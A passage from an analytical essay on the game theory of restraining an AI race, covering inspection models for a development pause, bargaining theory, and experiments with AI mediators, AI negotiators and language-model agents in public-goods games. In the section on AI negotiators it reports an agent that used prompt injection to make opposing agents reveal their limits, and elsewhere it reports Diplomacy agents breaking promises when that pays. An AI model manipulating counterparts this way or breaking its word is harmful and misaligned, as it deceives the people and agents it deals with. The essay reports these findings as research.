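Inspections cost each country 27m. Since an agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if

w ≥ 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Rate of detection needed per month | Each country's payoff after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
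| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter a breakout, but they would cost so much that both countries would prefer to race.

The agreement lasts longer if it is worth more. If both countries also do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the risk of catastrophe under the agreement falls from 10 to 6.8 percent in Gan's model, and cooperation remains possible until month 25.5. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to month 31.8. The model stops applying then because a cheat could no longer catch up before the end of the 36-month pause in Gan's example. This does not mean that the agreement fails at that point. If inspections instead cost twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start.

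A slow response shortens the agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the agreement ends in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. Closely matched rivals also have less time. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind but with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. These two rivals could not agree at the original cost of inspection, but they could at half that cost. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing firms, a longer period of hidden progress also makes pacing harder to sustain.

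These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection without evidence. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets aside the leader's own chance to cheat by giving the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to it. If that period shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

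The most questionable assumption is that a follower wins something decisive as soon as it passes the paused leader. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart after 36 months and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that achievement mattered, the follower's temporary lead would not be decisive. How soon the follower could overtake the leader matters most if even a temporary lead is dangerous, for instance because a state could use it to attack.

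Gan's payoffs also assume milder dangers than the scenario behind the rest of the model, and a very great danger can make cheating harder to punish. In that scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, and the follower knows this, so no inspection can deter it from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous and the threat to restart more believable. At the original cost of inspection, an agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

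The model leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. Including them would probably make the agreement end sooner, because a shorter response time requires closer inspection. But the agreement is time-limited only because computing power keeps growing. A treaty that also stopped countries from adding chips would largely remove that limit, although their citizens would give up some of the benefits of existing AI.

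One of the most ambitious proposals is the AI Futures Project's "Plan A". As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and both countries would train models only in audited clusters. The five-year pause is far longer than any period in Gan's main example, so the plan would need inspections to become cheaper over time, or tight limits on new chips.

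### What optimists and sceptics each need

The optimistic case allows for imperfect inspection, but it requires dangerous AI projects to keep needing large numbers of chips, so that a breakout leaves evidence. It also requires inspectors to have perhaps a one-in-three or one-in-two chance of finding that evidence within a few months, and the wronged state to be willing and able to respond. Each side must also trust the inspection devices before it agrees to a pause, so engineers would have to build and test them while the race continued.

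Every arms treaty has left room for some undetected cheating, so that possibility alone does not prove the sceptics right. Their case is strong if a single successful breakout would bring lasting dominance, because the gain from cheating, G, would then be so large that even a 90 percent chance of detection might not deter it. It is also strong if better algorithms let a small hidden site do dangerous work, or if any inspection close enough to be useful would expose secrets that a government could not risk revealing.

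Researchers could test some of this without a treaty. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and "red teaming", in which experts try to defeat a system before anyone relies on it. Two friendly countries could go further by each hiding a training run among its ordinary data centres for the other's inspectors to find. Repeated trials would give a first estimate of m, the monthly rate of detection, and show how much the inspectors learned beyond what they needed to know.

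## Whether AI helps parties bargain

Two states that could check each other's restraint would still have to settle on terms. Each knows better than its rival what it would accept, and each can gain by hiding it. As a result, a deal that would help both can fail. A theorem from 1983 limits how far the skill of a mediator or negotiator alone can prevent such failures.

### Why a worthwhile deal can fail

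Suppose State B wants to send inspectors into one of State A's data centres and will pay for access. Granting access costs A an amount c, which only A knows, and is worth v to B, which only B knows. Each thinks the other's number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If v is greater than c, any price between c and v benefits both states, as in Fearon's bargaining range.

In one procedure, both parties name a figure at the same time, and if B's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose B's value v is 0.8 and A names its true cost. B's expected gain is 0.16 if it names 0.8, but 0.21 if it names 0.53, because the lower price more than makes up for the deals it loses. A has the same reason to exaggerate its cost.

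When both sides do this, there is an equilibrium in which B offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and A asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. The offer reaches the asking price only if

v − c ≥ 1/4.

If v is 0.8 and c is 0.6, B offers about 0.62 and A asks for 0.65, so the talks fail even though a deal would have created a gain of 0.2.

A better procedure would not solve the problem. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no rules can produce a deal whenever one is worthwhile, and only then, if both sides are free to stay out and nobody else puts in money. The proof assumes that the two values are independent, that each could fall anywhere in its range, and that the ranges overlap.

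The proof covers every form of bargaining because a neutral coordinator could ask each side for its true value or cost, work out how that side would have bargained, and do it on its behalf. Neither side would gain by lying, since the coordinator would already be using that side's best strategy. The proof therefore only needs to consider rules under which neither side gains by lying. B has no reason to understate its value if it pays A's cost, and A has no reason to overstate its cost if it receives B's value. But then each side gains v − c from a deal that creates only v − c in total, so an outsider must supply the other v − c. In this example the subsidy averages 1/6, which equals the expected gain from making every worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no scheme with a smaller average subsidy would work.

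Without a subsidy, the midpoint procedure is the best available here. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) gives its average gain as 9/64, about 84 percent of the possible 1/6. About 44 percent of the worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones.

More intelligent bargainers would not recover the missing 16 percent, because the theorem already assumes that both sides reason perfectly. Two AI delegates would each misstate their limits by the optimal amount, and they might do worse than people who are more honest than the theory predicts. Delegates that can read each other's code, as in a program equilibrium, avoid this problem only if the code contains each government's true limit and the government cannot enter a false one.

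### What could recover the lost deals

The most direct remedy is outside money, which might come from third countries that would suffer from a race and so would pay A and B to agree. But in the example they would have to pay 0.167 on average to recover 0.026 of lost gains, so they would do it only if they themselves benefited greatly from the agreement. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a slightly more hopeful result, that a third party with no private information can make efficient trade possible when the expected gains are large.

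A profit-seeking intermediary does the opposite. Myerson and Satterthwaite find that a broker who controls the only channel between the two sides earns most by allowing a deal only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2, which eliminates half of the possible gains. A company or government that owned the only mediating system both sides trusted would have a similar incentive.

Verified information could do more, even if it isn't detailed. Suppose a trusted system could confirm only whether each side's number was above or below 1/2. If v is above and c is below, both sides gain by trading at a price of 1/2. If both numbers are in the same half, the two sides face the original problem on a smaller scale. Overall, they would capture about 96 percent of the possible gains instead of 84 percent.

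Revealing everything is attractive to one side only if the other does it too. If a system verified A's cost but not B's value, only a price equal to A's cost would guarantee a deal whenever B's value exceeded that cost, and A would gain nothing. A gains 0.07 on average under the midpoint procedure, and each side would average 0.083 if the system verified both numbers and the sides split the difference. A government should therefore refuse an AI that could read its papers but not the other government's. The number of chips in a building is a physical fact, but it is unclear what such a system would read to learn the least a cabinet would accept, which may not exist until the cabinet has to decide.

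Negotiators can also link issues. Suppose two states have ten similar questions to settle and each may call only five of them vital. A state that exaggerates its interest in one question has one fewer claim to make on the others. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that under rules of this kind the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of similar, independent issues grows. AI could help by keeping track of hundreds of clauses and their possible trades, which is hard for people. But linking does not always work. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) finds that the old obstacle remains when one side owns several identical assets. When each side owns a different asset, the obstacle can be overcome only if the assets are worth more together than apart.

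The theorem also leaves some room of its own. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, lists conditions that soften it:

- If the thing being traded is divisible, efficient exchange may be possible. Restraint often is divisible, since a pause can be longer or shorter and a limit on chips higher or lower.
- If the two sides' private information is correlated, payments can depend on how well their reports match. Two governments that judge the danger of AI from much the same research are probably in this position.
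- If talks can continue, the parties eventually reach every worthwhile deal, but they pay for it in delay. For rivals in an AI race, delay means more racing.

McAfee also finds that parties tend to lose only a small share of the gains from a deal when those gains are large. At the extreme, if everybody knows that a deal is worth more to B than it could cost A, one price suits both and they lose none of the gains. So if an AI race is as dangerous as some models assume, and both governments know it, hidden preferences are probably not the main reason they would fail to agree.

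### AI as mediator

The best-known experiment on AI mediation is about political opinions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind for small groups, usually of five. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings in a simulated election to select the best statements. Group members then rank these themselves, criticise the winner, and receive revised versions.

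The experiments had 5,734 participants, all in Britain. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's statements with a human mediator's and preferred the system's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were randomly chosen participants who had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. The system's statements were about 20 words longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

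Groups became less divided after mediation. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller camp's share of a group from the larger camp's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Scores did not change when people only read one another's opinions, with no mediator. But views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so mediation itself may matter more than having an AI do it.

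The system's revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. Minorities made up 29 percent of the groups on average and had 29 percent of the weight in the first statements, but 36 percent in the revised ones. In a separate assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions but did not move on Brexit.

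That last result is probably the most relevant to rival states, whose disputes look more like the one over Brexit than the one over the voting age. The participants also had nothing to give up, since they were only agreeing on a paragraph, whereas an agreement between states could require one of them to close a data centre.

They also had little reason to lie. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mediator that weighs how strongly people feel would reward anyone who exaggerates. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, which makes exaggeration harder. But a ranking doesn't show how much a government would pay for its first choice, and parties need to know that to bargain over compensation. The paper also notes that people who never meet may speak more freely but do not build trust, and that a statement drawn from a thousand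 opinions would be hard to check.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, studied something closer to a conflict. Each of 164 people played a seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey, and an AI always played the angry buyer. They argued about a refund, their bad reviews of each other, and apologies, with an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator, or no mediator.

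The AI mediator suggested a trade-off after 38 percent of the messages, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. The sellers' negative emotion, as scored by another language model, fell by about a quarter after the AI mediator's messages. When the two sides' priorities differed most, leaving the most room for a trade, the AI seemed to help them find a more valuable deal than the human mediators did, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

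Yet the AI mediator did not clearly produce more deals. Talks broke down in 47 percent of disputes with the AI mediator, 54 percent with no mediator and 58 percent with a human one, and differences of this size could easily be chance in a study this small. The mediators could also see each side's stated top priorities, so the experiment removed much of the secrecy that makes bargaining hard. It is evidence that AI can identify trades when given the parties' preferences. Sellers' priorities also shifted, with only a moderate match between what they reported before and after the dispute.

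AI may be more useful before the parties meet. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that interviews each side privately to prepare it for mediation. In two studies of a quarrel between roommates, people said the system had prepared them about as well as professional mediators did. A foreign ministry could use such a system to clarify its aims without telling its rival anything.

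### AI as negotiator

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition modelled on Robert Axelrod's tournaments of prisoner's dilemma strategies. The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, each wrote instructions for an AI negotiator. Every negotiator then faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. Some negotiations were only about price, while others, such as those over a lease or a job offer, covered several issues on which the two sides could trade concessions.

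Warm agents, which were told to be friendly and understanding, reached deals more often. In negotiations with several issues they also earned more overall, although they earned less per deal. Agents told to be dominant took more from the deals they closed but created less value with the other side. Suppose a warm agent closes 80 percent of its negotiations at 50 points each, a dominant one closes 60 percent at 60 points, and failed negotiations earn nothing. The warm agent averages 40 points and the dominant one 36. The advantage of warmth grows when a breakdown does more harm, and a breakdown between nuclear powers can do a great deal.

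The best all-round agent prepared at length before each negotiation, working out its goals, its walk-away point and what the other side probably wanted. It kept this reasoning hidden. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time, among the highest rates in the competition, and ranked near the top for both the value it created and the share it took.

The agent that took the largest share for itself used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that made opposing agents disclose their bargaining positions. It then pressed for terms close to the limits they had revealed. Its opponents rated it among the worst in the competition to deal with. As in the inspection example, only one side's information was exposed, but here it was taken without consent. A government that sent an AI delegate to negotiate would have to trust it with secrets and be sure that no message from the other side could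 make it reveal them.

All these agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the large differences between them came from their instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had various language models buy and sell on behalf of users, and found that the deal a user got also depended heavily on which model represented them. Some models overspent or accepted unreasonable terms.

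A state with the weaker delegate could protect itself by insisting on simple rules. In the inspection example, a fixed price of 1/2 that each side can only accept or refuse captures 75 percent of the possible gains, compared with 84 percent for the best procedure. Clever play does not help under a fixed price, because each side should accept whenever the price suits it. It may be reasonable to give up nine percentage points of the possible gains to avoid being outwitted. But the two states would still have to agree on the price, and a stronger delegate could help its side in that negotiation.

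### Agreements that players can break

A deal in these experiments took effect as soon as both sides accepted it. The board game Diplomacy is a better test of promises because its players are free to break them. Seven players, each running a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously.

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI that played Diplomacy in an online league against people who mostly thought it was human. It chose its moves with a planning system and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. Over 40 games it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than once. Meta had tried to make Cicero largely honest, but Peter Park and colleagues later pointed to games in which it broke promises. Cicero is good evidence that an AI can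 win people's cooperation without a contract. It is weaker evidence about shared gains, because one player's territory in Diplomacy is another's loss.

*Negotiation and Honesty in Artificial Intelligence Methods for the Board Game of Diplomacy* (Kramár et al., 2022) examines when agreements between AI players last. Agents that could agree on joint moves beat agents that could not. But agents that accepted agreements and then broke them when that benefited them did better than honest ones. Honest agents reduced this advantage somewhat by refusing to negotiate further with an agent that had cheated, and removed most of it by actively working against that agent for the rest of the game.

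The researchers then tuned a cheating player to do as well as possible against players that punished in this way. It kept nearly all its agreements and broke the few others mostly late in the game, when the other players had little time or strength left to retaliate. The theory of repeated games predicts such cheating as a known end approaches. The result suggests that AI delegates could keep agreements without a court only while punishment remains possible.

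### Settling on one of several good outcomes

Even sides that trust each other may hold out for different versions of a deal. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025) found this to be a particular weakness of the models it tested, which played many kinds of two-player game for ten rounds at a time. The models did well in games where looking after their own interests was enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 was effective but unforgiving, and after a single defection by its partner it defected for the rest of the game.

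GPT-4 did badly in a game called the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. Suppose that matching on A's favourite gives A 3 points and B 2, matching on B's favourite gives the reverse, and failing to match gives both nothing. If they take turns between the two favourites, each averages 2.5 points a round. If each insists on its own favourite, both get 0 every round. People often settle into taking turns, but GPT-4 tended to stick to its own favourite, even when its partner alternated in a plain pattern.

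GPT-4 could identify the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move before choosing its own, it began to alternate and coordinated better with human players. The model is now several generations old, and newer ones may not need the prompt. But the underlying difficulty does not depend on the model. A and B can take turns because they can repeat a small game, while two governments deciding who leads in AI, or whose inspectors go in first, may make that decision only once.

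### From the laboratory to a treaty

The participants in these studies played for a few dollars or for nothing. Higher stakes make a breakdown in bargaining more damaging, which favours the patient search for trades that AI already seems good at. But they also give each side more reason to bluff, to attack the other side's delegate, or to spend heavily on a better delegate of its own.

Secrecy is the larger gap. The AI mediator in the jersey dispute had access to both sides' priorities, and the Habermas Machine's participants wrote theirs down freely. A government would hesitate to reveal its real limits to a system built by a company in the rival country, or in any country whose intelligence services might read the logs. The sealed computers proposed for inspections might help, but they would have to withstand the kind of manipulation that worked well in the negotiation competition.

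The case for AI negotiators is also weaker when negotiations are rare. Vaccaro and colleagues needed 100 to 200 negotiations per agent to rank agents reliably. A state may sign one treaty on advanced AI in a decade, so it could not learn from experience whether its AI negotiator was good at such treaties. Success with thousands of supply contracts would be weak evidence that it was.

No court would enforce the resulting agreement. Even the perfect mediator in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem only decides who should give what to whom, and the theorem assumes that they then do it. An AI that found an ideal division of chips between the United States and China would improve the terms of an agreement, but it would not make either side more likely to keep it unless those terms lowered the gain from cheating or made cheating easier to see. A capable negotiator could help most by searching for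 packages that both sides can check and carry out in the small steps that Jervis recommended.

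## What public-goods experiments show about people and AI agents

A safer pace of AI development would be a public good, and even good bargaining cannot settle who contributes to it as long as states that stay out of an agreement still benefit. Economists have studied this problem in laboratory experiments since at least the 1980s, and AI researchers now run the same experiments with language models.

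In the usual public-goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token returns 0.4 to the player who gave it and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Each player finishes the round with 32 tokens if all four give everything, and with 20 if nobody gives. But if one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player finishes with 44 and the others with 24 each. Giving nothing earns a player the most whatever the others do, just as racing does in the prisoner's dilemma.

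People are more generous than this predicts, at least at first. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), they typically give about half their tokens in the first round and then gradually less, without falling to zero. Contributions decline partly because many players give only if others do, so a few free riders can reduce giving even in a group where most members were willing to contribute.

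### What punishment changes and costs

In 2000 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings after each round. Players punished free riders even when they would not meet again, and cooperation became almost complete in groups that stayed together.

Özgür Gürerk and colleagues later let players choose each round between a group that could punish and reward its members and a group that could not. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 93 percent chose the first group by the final rounds. Free-riding in that group had almost disappeared by then.

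In that design, a punishment costs the punisher one token and its target three, so it takes four punishment tokens to cancel the 12 tokens that a player in the four-player game gains by giving nothing instead of 20. This costs the group 16 of the 48 tokens that full cooperation adds each round. Punishment on this scale is worthwhile only if the threat soon makes it unnecessary. Each player would also prefer to let someone else do the punishing. Countries that impose trade sanctions on a treaty-breaker face the same problem.

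### Giving enough to avoid a disaster

The standard public-goods game includes no risk of disaster, so the game that Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues used in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008) is a closer match to a shared AI hazard. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, six people each received 40 euros and could give 0, 2 or 4 euros in each of ten rounds. If the group collected 120 euros, everyone kept what they had not given. If it collected less, they all lost their remaining money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

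If each player gives 20 euros, each is sure of keeping 20. If nobody gives, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of disaster. Paying is better for the group when

20 > 40(1 − p),

which is true when p is above 50 percent. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, prove that reaching the target can then be an equilibrium. At a risk of 90 percent, for example, a player who gave nothing while the others paid their shares would make the group fail and expect 4 euros instead of 20. But giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because no player can reach the target alone. At high risk the game is therefore a trust dilemma with six players.

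The groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 percent and in none when it was 10 percent. Failure at 10 percent makes sense, since players who give nothing can expect to keep 36 euros on average. Failure at 90 percent is harder to explain. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most of the groups that failed missed the target by a small margin, so their members gave most of the money needed and still faced a 90 percent risk of disaster.

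This supports only part of the case that shared danger makes restraint rational. People did respond to a greater risk, but half of the groups failed to reach an equilibrium that would have left everyone better off, even though they could see every contribution and had no military rivalry. Talking might have helped. In a similar game described in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could tell one another how they felt and what they expected did better, even in culturally mixed groups, although committed free riders did not respond to these messages.

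### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew the target they had to reach. Suppose instead that they know only that it lies between 60 and 180 euros, with every value equally likely, and that missing it always means disaster. If each player gives 20 euros and keeps 20, the pool of 120 has a 50 percent chance of being enough, so each expects to end up with 10 euros. A player who gives one euro less keeps 21 and lowers the group's chances by less than one percentage point, and so expects about 10.3 euros.

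Everyone has the same reason to keep cutting back until each is giving about 14 euros. The group then has only a 21 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and each player's expected payoff is about 5.5 euros. If each gave 25 euros, the chance would be 75 percent and the expected payoff 11.25 euros. Uncertainty about the target turns the trust dilemma back into something like a prisoner's dilemma.

A little uncertainty doesn't cause this harm. If the target lies between 115 and 125 euros, the players can guarantee success by each giving just under 21 euros. A player who gave one euro less would save that euro but add a 10 percent chance of losing about 20, an expected loss of about 2 euros. In this example, cooperation breaks down once the range is wider than about 18 euros.

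Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a dividing line of this kind and tested it in the laboratory. As they expected, behaviour near the line was highly sensitive to the amount of uncertainty. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarises the wider experimental literature as showing that groups coordinate well when they know the threshold and that disaster is "all but guaranteed" when they don't. Groups still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

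This suggests that restraint in AI will be difficult. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* know where the safety threshold is, but no government knows how capable an AI system can become before its developers lose control of it. If estimates of that threshold differ as widely as they seem to, each state can assume that one more step probably won't cross it. Research that narrowed the range of estimates could therefore make restraint easier, even if it didn't make the systems themselves safer.

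### AI that helps people contribute

One way AI has helped people in such games is by playing for them. In 2022 Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues had people play a collective-risk game through artificial agents. Groups that delegated succeeded more often than groups of people who made their own decisions. Delegating commits people to a plan, so they can't abandon it in anger or fear when someone else gives too little. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with agents, and participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people would.

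AI can also design the rules. In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind trained a system to find rules that most players would vote for when dividing the proceeds of a common fund. The players had started with unequal amounts, and a majority voted for the system's rules over a human-designed alternative. The system's rules compensated for unequal starting wealth and penalised free riders.

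In 2023 Kevin McKee and colleagues used AI to recommend which players should interact. By the end of the game, 78 percent of choices were cooperative, compared with 43 percent in groups with fixed connections. The system moved free riders into small neighbourhoods of cooperators rather than isolating them, and there they tended to start contributing.

States could borrow ideas from these experiments, particularly on how much a poorer or weaker country should contribute. But the experimenters could enforce redistribution, and no one can force it on the United States or China. The delegation result also helps governments only if they cannot easily overrule their delegates.

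### Do reasoning models free-ride?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted Gürerk's experiment for language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy had 20 tokens to contribute and chose whether to join the group with punishments and rewards. The multiplier was 1.6, so a token given in a group of seven returned about 0.23 to the giver. The prompt set no goal. Some of the models were "reasoning" models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

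| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk's experiment) | 18.3 | Close to zero by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
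| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

All five reasoning entries, in the lower half of the table, contributed less than any ordinary model. o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero, and its written explanations described free-riding as the best way to maximise its own payoff.

More reasoning did not always reduce cooperation in the table, though. o3-mini contributed more at higher levels of reasoning effort, although it also free-rode more often at the highest level. That result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer generations have since surpassed them.

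The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. People punished more than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more than it punished. Even so, punishment greatly reduced the earnings of o3-mini at high effort. Each copy would have earned about 47.5 tokens a round from contributions alone, but the copies averaged 37, so punishment must have destroyed more than ten tokens per copy. That average was below the 40 tokens each would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

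### What the story and the ending change

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) was a much broader test, with 15 models and 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, most of them versions of well-known two-player games. In each scenario, two copies of the same model chose without communicating. They reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 percent of cases. The rate was 47 percent in prisoner's dilemmas, 57 percent in trust dilemmas and 77 percent in games of chicken.

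In one scenario, a defence minister has to decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or accelerate. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended acceleration, which was typical of both. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. GPT-5.2 cooperated 59 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the much older GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.5 also produced written reasoning, so reasoning alone does not explain which models defect. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and how well its copies did together. The developers have since released stronger versions of most of these models.

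The wording of the problem strongly affected the models' choices. When the researchers added explicit payoffs to the stories, models made the socially best choice about 11 percentage points less often in prisoner's dilemmas and chicken. When the researchers removed the story and left only the numbers, models defected in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. A foreign ministry that gave its AI adviser a payoff table could therefore get more aggressive advice than one that described the same situation in prose.

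Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the scenarios, such as payments, penalties and a trusted mediator that privately recommends a move to each side. The mediator helped most, raising the rate of socially best choices by 31 percentage points across six models. But the researchers told the models in the prompt that the mediator was trustworthy, which rival states would not take for granted. In chicken, crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts, as models that heard the other side would swerve often drove straight on.

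Knowing when a game will end affects how some models play. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, by Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), groups of three copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large played a public-goods game that they knew would last ten rounds. They contributed more when the multiplier was higher, and less as the end approached. Contributions usually fell faster with instructions in Vietnamese than in English. When told to be selfish, the models contributed at most about 2 percent of the time.

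In a working draft, Teo found a different pattern in the older Qwen 2.5 models. Their contributions stayed level or rose during the game, whereas people's would have fallen. The models gave more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not cut back in the last round even when the prompt identified it. Teo concludes that these models recognise the type of game and respond to that, without working backwards from the final round as game theory assumes players do.

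### Hundreds of agents

Public goods are usually harder to provide in large groups, but most experiments with language models use only a few agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided the expense of running hundreds of models at once by having each model write strategies as code. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies that favoured either the group or the individual. The strategies then played a public-goods game, a collective-risk game and a game about harvesting a shared resource.

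The researchers simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of higher earners. The table shows the total payoff the users eventually achieved, on a scale from 0 percent (the worst possible) to 100 percent (the best possible).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games. In groups of four, chance sometimes puts several cooperators together, and their success encourages others to copy them. But part of the difference in the public-goods game arises because the multiplier stayed at 2, so a contribution of 1 returned 0.5 to the giver in a group of four and only 0.03 in a group of 64.

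The handful of states that can build the most advanced AI are closer to the group of four, while the companies, agencies and users that will run AI agents are closer to the group of 64. An agreement that depended on voluntary restraint by all of those companies, agencies and users would probably fail. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) suggests one remedy. In the study, agents share a resource, can punish one another, learn from those who do well and vote on a common rule. Punishment and learning helped cooperation develop in several models, although some sustained it better than others.

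### Paying a fair share whatever the risk

The Huynh study from October 2026 repeated Milinski's game with newer models to test whether they cooperate for the reasons game theory gives. Six copies of the same model played together at each of 11 levels of risk, from zero to 100 percent. The five models tested were production versions of the kind companies might use to run many agents, not the most capable systems available at the time.

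| Model | Average given at zero risk, out of 40 | Games that reached the target | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

On success rates alone, three of these models did far better than Milinski's volunteers. But all five except GPT-5.6 Luna paid even when there was no risk of disaster, and all except Grok 4.20 gave about the same amount at every level of risk above zero. A group that gave nothing when the risk was below 50 percent and exactly enough when it was above would have averaged 25.5.

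Grok 4.20 always reached the target but kept contributing long afterwards. Qwen3-235B contributed steadily for nine rounds and then usually gave nothing in the last round, so its groups missed the target by one round's contributions.

These models seem to contribute an equal share by default, which happens to be an equilibrium when the risk is high. When researchers asked separately, three of them could usually identify which choice had the higher payoff at a given risk, yet they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. Risk aversion could explain contributing when the risk of losing everything is 10 percent, but not when it is zero.

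The habit was also easy to remove. When the prompt added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 20 to 1.4. With this prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 at a 10 percent risk and 20.1 at 90 percent. A government would presumably tell its delegate to serve the national interest, so the cooperative behaviour of a model without a stated goal is weak evidence of how that delegate would act.

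### Why the difference matters between rivals

Cooperating out of habit and being able to find a cooperative equilibrium look the same when every player is a copy of the same model. They lead to different behavior when the other players are different, because a player that cooperates out of habit may keep cooperating after others cheat.

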